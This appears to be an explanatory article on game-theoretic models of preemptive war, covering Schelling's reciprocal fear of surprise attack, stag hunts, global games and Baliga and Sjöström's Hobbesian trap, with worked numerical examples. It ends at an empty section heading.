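# Attacking out of fear of being attacked: global-game models of preemption and strategic risk

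## What does it mean to attack out of fear?

Two sides can both prefer peace and still go to war because each fears that the other will strike first. Political scientists and economists call an attack preemptive when the attacker expects to be attacked soon and does better by not waiting. Historians have explained wars this way since Thucydides wrote about Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. The mathematical treatment grew out of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to consider a surprise attack by the other. It uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

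The problem's usual name comes from *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958), a paper the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear the other's fear. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. The chapter starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think that the householder thinks he wants to shoot, and so on. Each man would be defending himself against the other's self-defence. Schelling saw the same structure in business partners who might run off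 with the joint funds, and in a gang whose members might inform on one another.

### Fear, greed and timing

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. He called the causes competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, leave reputation aside and study how the other two motives, greed and fear, act on each other. A greedy side would attack even if it knew for certain that its opponent would stay peaceful, but a fearful side would not.

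Hobbes argued that because some men enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, others who would gladly live within modest bounds have to attack too, or they will not survive long. In real cases, the two motives are hard to tell apart. Baliga and Sjöström mention the Crimean War, in which Czar Nicholas I may have wanted to restore his honour as protector of the Orthodox religion or to control the Turkish Straits. A wish to control the Straits could come from either greed or fear.

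A side may also attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger later, even if the rival is planning nothing at present. This is a preventive attack. Thucydides records arguments for both preemption and prevention in speeches given before the Peloponnesian War. Envoys from Corcyra argued for preemption, telling Athens that war with Sparta was coming in any case and that it should strike first. Envoys from Corinth argued for prevention, scolding Sparta for waiting to face the Athenians until they had become stronger. Statesmen often blend the two. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls that Bismarck compared preventive war to killing oneself for fear of dying, yet also held that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy pick the moment. A model of a single, simultaneous choice can represent preemption, but prevention needs a model in which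 strength shifts over time and is treated mostly in bargaining theories of war.

### Four payoffs

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, boil the situation down to two sides that choose, at the same moment, whether to stay peaceful or attack. In their version the choice comes round again each period for as long as peace holds, so the payoff from peace is the value of a peace that lasts. Four numbers then describe one side's position. V is its payoff from lasting peace and F its payoff from striking a peaceful opponent. W is what it gets when both attack at once, and S is what it gets when it stays peaceful and the opponent strikes. The units are arbitrary. Take V = 10, F = 7, W = 4 and S = 0, the same for both sides:

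| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | V = 10 | S = 0 |
| Attack | F = 7 | W = 4 |

The payoffs satisfy F > W > S, meaning that striking first is better than striking together, which is better than being struck without striking. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this a first-strike advantage. According to Jervis, the continental powers in 1914 believed their armies had this advantage but their navies did not, since everyone knew how dangerous submarines, mines and coastal fortifications were to an attacking fleet. The navies therefore prepared to defend.

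Most of the theory depends on two differences in the table. The predatory incentive, F − V, is what a side gains by attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful. Here it is 7 − 10 = −3, so a side has no reason to attack out of greed. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is what a side gains by attacking an opponent that is going to attack anyway. Here it is 4 − 0 = 4.

A best reply is the choice that gives a side the highest payoff, given what the other side does. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In the example, the best reply to peace is peace, since 10 is more than 7, and the best reply to attack is attack, since 4 is more than 0. The example therefore has two equilibria, one in which neither side attacks and one in which both do. Both sides prefer the peaceful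 one, where each gets 10 rather than 4.

A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who stays while another leaves gets nothing. Jervis used the story as a model of international politics, in which cooperation and disarmament correspond to catching the stag.

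Small changes to the payoffs produce different games. If F rises to 12, attacking a peaceful opponent yields more than peace, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the best choice whatever the other side does. If war also becomes so destructive that W falls to −5, the game becomes chicken, in which the worst outcome is that both sides attack.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (V, F, W, S) | Best reply to peace | Best reply to attack |
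|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | V > F > W > S | 10, 7, 4, 0 | Peace | Attack |
| Prisoner's dilemma | F > V > W > S | 10, 12, 4, 0 | Attack | Attack |
| Chicken | F > V > S > W | 10, 12, −5, 0 | Attack | Peace |

Fear has opposite effects in the stag hunt and in chicken. In a stag hunt, a side that comes to expect an attack becomes more willing to attack. Economists call the two sides' actions strategic complements, which in the notation here means that W − S is larger than F − V. In chicken, the same expectation makes a side back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, links complements to escalation and substitutes to deterrence, and cites a textbook contrast in which the political scientist Joseph Nye describes the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. In the prisoner's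 dilemma, greed is enough to motivate an attack even without fear.

The choice of game therefore matters. Baliga notes that Hobbes is usually read as describing life without government as a prisoner's dilemma, a reading the philosopher John Rawls applied to treaties between states. But Hobbes's first law of nature fits a stag hunt better. Under that law, people should seek peace as far as they can hope to obtain it, and use every advantage of war when they cannot.

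### How much fear is enough?

Suppose that a side in the example puts the chance of an attack by its opponent at p. If it stays peaceful it can expect 10(1 − p), because it gets 10 when the opponent is peaceful and 0 otherwise. If it attacks it can expect 7(1 − p) + 4p, or 7 − 3p. Attacking pays more when

7 − 3p > 10 − 10p, that is, when p > 3/7.

So a side that would never attack a peaceful neighbour will attack once it puts the danger above about 43 per cent. For any stag hunt the tipping point is

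p* = (V − F) / [(V − F) + (W − S)].

V − F is the loss from attacking an opponent that meant no harm, and W − S is the loss from wrongly holding back. Schelling states the same rule as odds.

Jervis's advice on how to make cooperation likelier follows from the formula. He recommends raising the gains from mutual cooperation (V), cutting the gains from exploiting the other side (F), making a breakdown worse for both sides (lowering W) and improving the outcome for a side that cooperates alone (raising S). Each step raises p*, so a side can tolerate more suspicion before it attacks. He gives most weight to S. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today may chase the rabbit even though he loves venison and trusts his companions. In the example, lowering S from 0 to −10 drops the tipping point from 3/7 (about 43 per cent) to 3/17 (about 18 per cent).

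In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against an opponent who chooses each with probability one half. In the example, attacking yields 5.5 against such an opponent and staying peaceful yields 5. Attack is therefore risk-dominant, even though mutual peace gives each side two and a half times as much as mutual attack.

### Does fear feed on itself?

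None of this explains where p comes from. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players could reason their way from a low p to a high one, and his first attempts failed. He tried writing down the chance that the other side wants to attack, then the chance that it thinks I want to, then the chance that it thinks I think it wants to. He objected that nothing generates such a series, because each term is a fresh guess.

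Schelling next gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. He also assumed that two players who see that peace is the best outcome for both will choose it. His payoffs were 1 for peace, 0.5 for an unanswered strike, 0 for mutual attack and −0.5 for the victim of a strike, so a side does better by attacking once the chance of being attacked exceeds one half. With a 20 per cent risk on each side, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and choosing attack against a side that chooses peace is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's risk is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the risky side, foreseeing this, attacks deliberately as well. The chance of war therefore either stays at the level set by accident and irrationality or jumps to certainty. Schelling also had the players move in turn, with each turn standing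 for one more cycle of suspicion, and the result was again all or nothing.

In one variant, an attack that looks like self-defence is partly motivated by greed. Suppose the risks are 60 per cent for one side and 20 per cent for the other. The steadier side attacks because it gets 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from peace, but part of that 0.2 comes from the chance of catching its opponent off guard. If it could not achieve surprise, attacking would yield 0 and peace 0.08, so it would hold back. That side gains by visibly weakening its own weapons or by paying for its enemy's alarm system. Schelling compares this to a man who buys a padlock for a partner too poor to afford one, so that each can lock the vault against the other and they can do business.

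The multiplier finally appears when Schelling adds false alarms. Each side relies on a warning system that can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will tell its operators to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This puts its opponent in more danger, so the opponent usually does the same. (However, a side can have reason to be more cautious if its opponent's warning system has become very reliable, because a mistaken attack is then less likely to achieve surprise.) The chance of war can rise step by step in this way even though both sides calculate sensibly.

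Both sides would be better off if they relaxed together. When the two sides are alike, each side's expected gain from surprising the other cancels its expected loss from being surprised. If peace is worth 1, each side's expected payoff is then (1 − P)², where P is the chance that a given side attacks when it should not. False alarms only raise P, so if the two sides had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none, provided that a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. Schelling thought that each side might at least be able to check that the other had no system. An agreement to make the alarms less sensitive would be harder to enforce, because each side may be unable to see the instructions the other has given its radar crews and might discover a violation only when it led to war.

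### The puzzle of the stag hunt

Jervis argued that hunters may fail to catch the stag even when there is no faulty equipment to cause false alarms, although he granted that various arrangements could help them cooperate. He added a further difficulty for states, the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Countries that want only to keep what they have can frighten one another in this way without meaning to.

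Jervis asked why a hunter should fear that another will give up his own first choice. He suggested that the other man might not understand the situation, might lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or might suspect that somebody else in the party is unreliable. These are reasonable worries about real people, but a theory of rational fear cannot simply assume that a hunter is confused, impulsive, or doubtful of the others.

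The difficulty becomes sharp when the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that peace is then an equilibrium exactly when neither side has a positive predatory incentive, whatever the values of W and S. In the example, S could be −1,000, so that a suspicion of three in a thousand would justify an attack, and peace would still be an equilibrium. The two sides might not reach it, because mutual attack is an equilibrium too, but neither has to fear that the other will attack out of greed.

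Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, argue against Jervis, whom they read as blaming irrationality for the spiral. They write that if everyone knows that the game is a stag hunt, it is not clear why rational players could not hold back. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) instead reads Jervis's dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral. Later theorists mostly dropped the assumption of common knowledge, as in global games, where each side sees its own slightly inaccurate signal of the same payoffs. It remains an open question what could raise either side's estimate of the danger above 3/7 when both know that they are in a stag hunt and each knows that the other knows it.

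## How can a small doubt about payoffs rule out peace?

Schelling assumed that rational players will settle on peace. The usual defence is that they would persuade each other to do so if they could meet, so each can reach the same conclusion alone. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, were not wholly convinced, because this argument almost amounts to assuming that the pair is rational as a group. They asked readers to imagine a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both gain if both accept, but the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. Carlsson and van Damme thought many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger first. Players in early laboratory experiments also often failed to reach the equilibrium that was best for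 everyone.

Carlsson and van Damme argued in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that even rational players who understand the game hesitate because they do not observe the payoffs exactly. In a global game, chance picks one game from a range of possible games, and each player observes it with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme proved that when two players have two actions each, and the errors shrink towards zero, rational players must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. If attack is risk-dominant in a stag hunt, even a tiny error therefore rules out peace. According to Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), van Damme later linked this "grain of doubt" to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack.

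### A war of uncertain cost

The argument is easiest to follow in a conflict game from Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap*. Attacking lowers a side's payoff by c, whatever the other side does. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5, and a side that is attacked while peaceful loses 90. If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 0.

| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
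|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | V = 0 | S = −90 |
| Attack | F = 5 − c | W = −c |

Baliga and Sjöström draw each side's cost independently. Here both sides face the same cost c, as they might if it depended on military technology or the price of oil.

If c is below 5, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. If c is above 90, peace is always better, because fighting would cost more than being attacked. These two ranges are called dominance regions. Between them the game is a stag hunt, and the general formula gives a tipping point of p* = (c − 5)/85. A side therefore attacks once it puts the chance of being attacked above 18 per cent if c is 20, or above 88 per cent if c is 80.

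If c were common knowledge, peace and war would both be equilibria at every cost between 5 and 90. Suppose instead that each side has its own estimate of c, which may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. All errors within that range are equally likely, and one side's error has no connection with the other's. Before the estimates arrive, all costs are equally likely across a wide range, which runs from below zero (a war that pays for itself) to well above 90. A side's estimate, x, is then also its best guess of the cost, and it does better by attacking whenever

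x < 5 + 85p,

where p is the chance that the other side attacks.

### Closing in from both ends

A side whose estimate is below 5 attacks, whatever it believes about its opponent. A side whose estimate is 6 would lose 1 by attacking a peaceful neighbour, so it would not attack out of greed. But the neighbour's estimate may be below 5, and with errors of up to 1 the chance of that is 12.5 per cent. This is above the tipping point at a cost of 6, which is only 1.2 per cent, so the side attacks. By the same reasoning, a side attacks at every estimate up to about 6.6.

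Both sides can work this out, so each now expects an attack from any opponent whose estimate is below 6.6. A side with an estimate of 8 has little reason to fear that its opponent's estimate is below 5, but it has to fear that it is below 6.6, and that is enough to make it attack. Attack is now certain at any estimate below 8.1, and this threshold rises with every further round of reasoning.

The same reasoning works down from the top. A side with an estimate above 90 stays peaceful. A side at 89 does too, because it would attack only if it were almost 99 per cent sure that its opponent would attack, and there is a 12.5 per cent chance that the opponent's estimate is above 90. The table shows how far the two regions have spread after a given number of rounds, for errors of up to 1 and for errors of up to 10.

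| Further rounds of reasoning | Errors of up to 1 | Errors of up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack below 5.0, peace above 90.0 | Attack below 5.0, peace above 90.0 |
| 1 | Attack below 6.6, peace above 88.4 | Attack below 15.2, peace above 79.8 |
| 2 | Attack below 8.1, peace above 86.9 | Attack below 22.4, peace above 72.6 |
| 3 | Attack below 9.4, peace above 85.6 | Attack below 27.8, peace above 67.2 |
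| 10 | Attack below 17.0, peace above 78.0 | Attack below 43.3, peace above 51.7 |
| No limit | Attack below 47.5, peace above 47.5 | Attack below 47.5, peace above 47.5 |

Smaller errors slow the process down but do not change where it ends. The region of attack cannot stop growing at any estimate k below 47.5. A side whose estimate is exactly k gives even odds that its opponent's estimate is lower than its own, so it puts the chance of an attack at one half or more. With p = 1/2, attacking is better at any estimate below 5 + 42.5 = 47.5. The side at k therefore strictly prefers to attack, as does a side slightly above k, so the region grows past k. The same argument in reverse extends the region of peace down to 47.5. This leaves a single threshold strategy, which is to attack if the estimate is below 47.5 and otherwise stay peaceful.

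Suppose the true cost is 40, so each side's estimate is between 39 and 41. Both sides attack, even though both know for certain that they are in a stag hunt and that war would cost each of them about 40 while peace would cost nothing.

This also settles the example with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, where the tipping point was 3/7. In a global game built around those payoffs, a side at the cutoff thinks the other is as likely to attack as not. Because one half is more than 3/7, the cutoff must lie where peace is more attractive than in the example, so the sides in the example attack.

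The cutoff here equals (5 − S)/2, so the loss from suffering a surprise attack now matters, which it did not under common knowledge. If that loss rose from 90 to 190, the sides would attack at every cost up to 97.5, even though neither had become greedier. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the danger behind this result strategic risk, the risk that the other side acts unexpectedly because it sees the situation slightly differently.

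The region below 5 is enough to rule out peace at costs up to 47.5. The region above 90 is needed only to rule out war at higher costs, and it is less plausible, since a side in that region would rather suffer an attack than join the fighting. Chassang and Padro i Miquel don't assume such a region. In their repeated version of the game, a side is always better off when both attack than when it suffers a surprise attack, so war remains an equilibrium however valuable peace is.

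### Why even odds?

The argument depends on the claim that a side whose estimate is at the cutoff thinks its opponent's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. Carlsson and van Damme justify this claim by comparing the two sides' errors. Since all costs in the neighbourhood were equally likely beforehand, a side with an estimate of 47.5 cannot infer from that estimate whether its own error is higher or lower than its opponent's. The two errors come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger.

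This reasoning does not depend on the size of the errors. A side that measures the cost to within a thousandth is still just as unsure whether its opponent's figure is higher or lower than its own. If its own figure and its opponent's cutoff are both 47.5, it expects (5 − 47.5)/2 − 47.5/2 = −45 from attacking and −90/2 = −45 from staying peaceful, so it is indifferent.

In reality, some costs are more likely than others before a government receives its estimate. Morris and Shin show that this stops mattering when the errors are small, because almost any smooth distribution is close to flat over a very short range. For the same reason, it does not matter how unlikely the dominance regions are, as long as they are possible. A government can think a cost below 5 is very unlikely and still end up at war because that cost is possible.

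### Knowing is not common knowledge

Costs that both sides have ruled out can still affect what they do, because each side has to consider what the other might believe about its own estimate. Take a side whose estimate is 40, with errors of up to 1. It knows that the cost is at least 39 and that its opponent's estimate is at least 38. But an opponent with an estimate of 38 would have to allow for a rival at 36, and that rival for one at 34. Each step lowers the possible estimate by 2, and after 18 steps it is below 5, where attack is dominant. Both sides know that they are in a stag hunt, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but not indefinitely. With errors of up to 0.01, the chain would take about 1,750 steps, but it would still reach the region where attack is dominant.

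Carlsson and van Damme pointed to a similar action at a distance in an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), one player learns whether a risky joint action would benefit them both. If it would, the two players' computers automatically send confirmations back and forth until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost. However many messages arrive, neither player can tell whether its last message or the reply to it was lost. In equilibrium they never take the joint action, just as if they had exchanged no messages.

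### Unequal costs and larger groups

Carlsson and van Damme's theorem also covers two sides with different payoffs. A side's deviation loss is what it would lose if it alone departed from an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two sides' deviation losses is larger. Each side's loss is 90 − c at war and c − 5 at peace, where c is that side's own cost, so attack is risk-dominant when the two costs sum to less than 95. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, likewise express risk dominance as a condition on the sum of the two sides' hostility.

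A very reluctant side can therefore attack because its opponent would attack on a slight suspicion. Suppose that war would cost one side 80 and the other 10, a total of 90. The first would attack only if it were 88 per cent sure of being attacked, but the second needs to be only 6 per cent sure. When the errors are small, the second side almost certainly attacks, and the first has good reason to expect this, so it attacks too.

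Peace becomes more fragile in a larger group. With n hunters, a hunter at the cutoff thinks the number of others who will stay at their posts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. If the hunt succeeds only when everybody stays, he gives it a 1/n chance of success. In a group of ten, each hunter would then abandon the stag whenever a hare was worth more than a tenth of his share of it.

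The theory is also less conclusive with more than two players. Carlsson and van Damme found that their method and three rival rules all selected the same equilibrium for two players but generally selected different ones for larger groups. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that small errors still leave a single outcome for any number of players and actions if the actions are complements, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin give the example of a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones, where the result depends on whose information is better. The two-sided conflict game does not have this problem, but a crisis among several allied and rival states might.

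### What if both sides read the same news?

So far each side has had only its own private estimate. Morris and Shin add a public one, which both sides see and know that the other sees. Let errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ for private estimates and τ for the public one, both measured as a fraction of the width of the stag-hunt range (here 85). The equilibrium is unique for every possible public estimate when

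(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the public estimate of the cost has a standard deviation of 10, the private estimates need a standard deviation of about 4 or less to guarantee a single cutoff. If the public standard deviation falls to 5, the private one has to fall to about 1. Better public information can therefore bring back multiple cutoffs. With a standard deviation of 5 for the public estimate and 3 for the private ones, and a public estimate of 47.5, the formula for the cutoff has three solutions, near 5, 47.5 and 90. The sides might then keep the peace over nearly the whole stag-hunt range or fight over nearly all of it.

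This happens because a side no longer sees even odds that its private estimate is the higher of the two. If its combined estimate is well above the public figure, it will suspect that its private estimate was unusually high and that its opponent's is closer to the public figure. It can then be fairly confident about its own rank, and confident players can coordinate on either outcome. Hellwig (2002), in *Public Information, Private Information, and the Multiplicity of Equilibria in Coordination Games*, also found that, in the limit, all the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if public information becomes precise fast enough compared with private information.

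The players' own behaviour can also provide public information. In work on speculative attacks and similar crises, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that a government's effort to prevent an attack reveals something about its strength, and that this can restore multiple equilibria. A year later they found multiple equilibria in a model where players act repeatedly and learn from the regime's survival so far.

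Defenders reply that the condition for uniqueness is met whenever private information is precise enough, and that even then the theory offers useful insights about public news. Suppose the public estimate is 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and private estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The equilibrium is unique, and the public estimate gets only about a twelfth of the weight in each side's own assessment of the cost. Yet the cutoff rises from 47.5 to about 65. A side that puts the cost at 60 attacks because it thinks the other side's estimate is probably lower. If the public estimate were 55 instead, the cutoff would fall to about 30, and the sides would keep the peace at many costs where private estimates alone would have led to war.

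Morris and Shin call this extra influence a publicity multiplier. They cite Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers pay a premium for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they sell things people want only if others buy them too, such as a particular make of computer, but not when they sell batteries. Whether a given conflict meets the theorem's condition is an empirical question. Two general staffs that rely on their own spies are close to Carlsson and van Damme's setting. Governments that mostly read the same newspapers and study the same satellite photographs may not be, in which case the theory does not predict whether peace will hold.

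### Does anyone reason like this?

Nobody in a crisis works through ten rounds of elimination, let alone an unlimited number, but Morris and Shin argue that a simpler rule leads to the same choice. A player can estimate the payoffs, suppose that the opponent is equally likely to attack or not, and choose the better action. In the conflict game, that means attacking at any estimate below 47.5, exactly as in the equilibrium. The rule gives the right choice even though the supposition is usually false. For example, at an estimate of 30 the opponent is almost certain to attack. Morris and Shin recommend the rule as a shortcut for finding the outcome, and they concede that it doesn't capture the reasoning that full rationality would require.

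Carlsson and van Damme acknowledged how much their hunters differ from Rousseau's. Rousseau's hunters did not think even about the next day, so they would hardly have worried about what one hunter thinks another is thinking. If people treat an unknown opponent as equally likely to choose either action, the theorem's prediction holds for a simpler reason than the one in its proof. Otherwise, the proof alone is a weak reason to expect people to behave as predicted.

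A subtler difficulty is that the model replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with common knowledge of how the errors arise. Morris and Shin admit that this is hard to defend literally, since the model was meant to avoid just this kind of unrealistic assumption. They defend the errors as a convenient way of generating doubts about doubts. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz 2016) later restated the argument without noisy signals. For a symmetric game with two actions, the argument depends on a shared belief that each player thinks they are equally likely to be the more or the less optimistic of the two.

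### Could a different small doubt bring peace?

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, raised the more damaging objection that a small doubt can select peace just as well as war. An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it by a belief about what the opponent might do, the opponent could justify that action in the same way, and so on. In a stag hunt, both peace and attack are rationalizable. They showed that, if the range of possible payoffs is wide enough, a small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The change can leave the player's beliefs about the payoffs, about the opponent's beliefs, and so on almost untouched up to any finite level.

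The conflict game shows how this could happen at a cost of 20, where Carlsson and van Damme predict war. At that cost, a side stays peaceful if it is more than 82 per cent sure that its opponent will. Suppose there is a chain of possible sides. The first has a cost of war above 90, so it is peaceful whatever its opponent does. Every later side has a cost of 20 and is 83 per cent sure that it is facing the side just before it in the chain. The second side is then peaceful because the first is, the third because the second is, and so on. A side far along the chain knows that both costs are 20, knows that its opponent knows this, and so on for many levels, but peace is still its only rational choice.

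Defenders can reply that this chain requires strange beliefs. If the two sides start with the same probabilities, each link has to be nearly five times as rare as the one before it. Most of the probability then belongs to the side that finds war unbearable, and a side far along the chain hardly ever exists. In Carlsson and van Damme's game, by contrast, neighbouring estimates are about equally likely. Kajii and Morris (1997) generalized the point with a test that Morris and Shin discuss. The test covers every way of adding doubt to a game under which, before anyone receives private information, the payoffs are very probably as stated. An equilibrium passes if every such variation has an equilibrium in which the players almost always follow it. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium passes.

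The reply works if the two sides share a view of how their doubts arose. Governments that have learned about each other from different wars and different archives may not, and then beliefs like those in the chain can't be ruled out. Small doubts can still determine whether there is peace or war, but the claim that they generally favour the risk-dominant outcome requires a further assumption about where the doubts come from.

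Carlsson and van Damme described a kind of doubt that does not rule out peace. In their example, each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across an irresistible hare. With two sides and a cost of 20, the equivalent is a small, independent chance that the opponent will attack regardless. If that chance is 5 per cent, it is below the tipping point of 18 per cent, so an ordinary side has no reason to attack if it expects an ordinary opponent to hold back. An ordinary opponent reasons the same way, so peace remains an equilibrium. The economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small independent disturbances can generally justify any equilibrium of the original game, so they give no reason to choose one over another.

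Carlsson and van Damme think the choice between modeling doubts as correlated or independent depends on the case. Shared uncertainty about a new weapon fits the global game, where doubts are correlated. Baliga and Sjöström argue that much of what moves a government to arm is particular to that government, such as a leader's pleasure in the prestige of nuclear status or a lucky contact with someone selling Soviet fissile material. Even if types are independent, a very small chance of meeting an aggressor can leave war as the only equilibrium when the types vary widely enough in how much they would gain or lose by arming.

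## How can a few aggressors make everyone else attack, and can talk prevent it?

*Arms Races and Negotiations*, by Baliga and Sjöström, analyzes the case where the two sides' costs of aggression are independent. Each side knows its own cost but only the probabilities of its opponent's possible costs, and it can't infer anything about its opponent's cost from its own. The aggressive choice in the paper is to build new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström think the model can also describe a decision to attack if the gain from striking a peaceful opponent is small. If that gain is large, the problem is to deter attacks motivated by greed.

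### How fear spreads

The simplest version is in Baliga and Sjöström's later article, *The Hobbesian Trap*. We can illustrate it with the payoffs of the earlier conflict game, in which a side gains 5 by striking a peaceful opponent and loses 90 if it is struck while peaceful. Each side now has its own cost of attacking, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. As before, a side attacks if c is below 5 + 85p, where p is the chance that the other side attacks.

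A side with a cost below 5 attacks whatever it expects the other to do, so each side has at least a 5 per cent chance of being attacked. A side with a cost of 8 would lose 3 by attacking a peaceful neighbour. But because p, the chance that the neighbour attacks, is at least 0.05, attacking is the better choice for any side with a cost below 5 + 85 × 0.05 = 9.25. At least 9.25 per cent of possible opponents therefore attack, which gives every side with a cost below 12.9 reason to attack too, and so on.

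Confidence spreads in the same way, starting with the sides that have the highest costs. A side with a cost above 90 would rather suffer an attack than fight, so there is at least a 10 per cent chance that an opponent will stay peaceful. That chance is enough to keep any side with a cost above 81.5 peaceful too.

| Further rounds of reasoning | Harm of 90: attack below | Harm of 90: peace above | Harm of 100: attack below |
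|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 81.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 74.3 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 68.1 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 44.5 | 43.1 |
| No limit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 |

With a harm of 90, the two regions meet at 33.3. Each extra percentage point of attackers leads another 0.85 of a point to attack out of fear, so the original 5 per cent grows to 5/(1 − 0.85) = 33.3 per cent. More than five in six of these attackers would have left a reliably peaceful neighbour alone. In equilibrium, both sides stay peaceful 44 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if only the true aggressors attacked.

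The share of types that attack is very sensitive to the harm from a surprise attack. Half of all types attack if the harm is 95, and 83 per cent do if it is 99. At 100, each percentage point of attackers frightens another 0.95 of a point into attacking, so the initial 5 per cent grows to 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 per cent. The fear can spread to everyone because every type would then rather fight than be struck.

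### Why is the cutoff lower than 47.5?

When the two sides shared a single uncertain cost, the same payoffs gave a cutoff of 47.5, because a side at that cutoff saw even odds that its opponent's estimate was lower. With private costs, the cutoff is 33.3, because a side with that cost sees only a one-in-three chance that its opponent's cost is lower, and 5 + 85/3 = 33.3. A side with a private cost of 40 therefore stays peaceful, while a side that estimates a shared cost at 40 attacks because it expects its opponent to have a similar estimate and to be just as nervous.

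Private costs don't always make peace more likely, though. If the harm is 95, the cutoff is 50 in both games. If the harm is 100, the cutoff in the global game rises only to 52.5, but with private costs everyone attacks. This is because a very reluctant side with private costs knows that nearly every opponent it could face is less reluctant. In the global game, it would take its own high estimate as a sign that the opponent's was high too.

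The two kinds of doubt also lead to different kinds of war. In the global game with small errors, both sides nearly always make the same choice. With private costs and a harm of 90, one side attacks a peaceful opponent 44 per cent of the time, and both attack only 11 per cent of the time.

### When does everyone attack?

Let G(c) be the chance that a side's cost is c or less, and let d be the harm from being struck while peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that

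G(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

A side that expects every type with a lower cost than its own to attack can expect to lose G(c) × d by staying peaceful, and loses at most c by attacking. If the condition holds, the expected loss from staying peaceful is greater than the cost of attacking for every type.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides then attack for certain, as long as no type would rather be struck than fight. Suppose instead that only sides with costs below some cutoff attacked. A side at the cutoff would be indifferent, so its cost would equal G(c) × d plus the chance of facing a peaceful opponent times the gain from attacking it. That would make its cost greater than G(c) × d, which the condition rules out.

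The argument works however small that gain is, as long as it is positive. With a harm of 100 and a gain of 0.01, only one side in ten thousand is a true aggressor, and everyone still attacks. If the gain were zero, there would also be an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

What matters more is how many sides are *nearly* aggressors. When all costs are equally likely, the condition holds if the harm is at least as large as the highest cost. It fails if low costs are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a cost of c or less is (c/100)², with a harm of 100 and a gain of 5. True aggressors are then 0.25 per cent of types, and there is an equilibrium in which only 0.28 per cent attack. (There is another in which everybody attacks.)

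The condition also fails if the sides know each other's costs fairly well. If each is 99 per cent sure that the other's cost is between 45 and 55, a side with a cost of 44 faces at most a 1 per cent chance of meeting a more aggressive type, which is too little to make it attack. The result therefore does not contradict Harsanyi's finding that both equilibria survive small independent doubts. The doubts in Baliga and Sjöström's model are small in that both sides are almost certainly in a stag hunt, but the result requires costs to vary widely.

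Fear must also be mutual for a few aggressors to make everyone else attack. In the example with a harm of 100, if one side's cost were public and above 9.75, there would be an equilibrium in which that side held back and the other attacked only if it was a true aggressor, which has a 5 per cent chance. The known side would accept that risk, and its opponent would not fear an attack.

### A break in the chain

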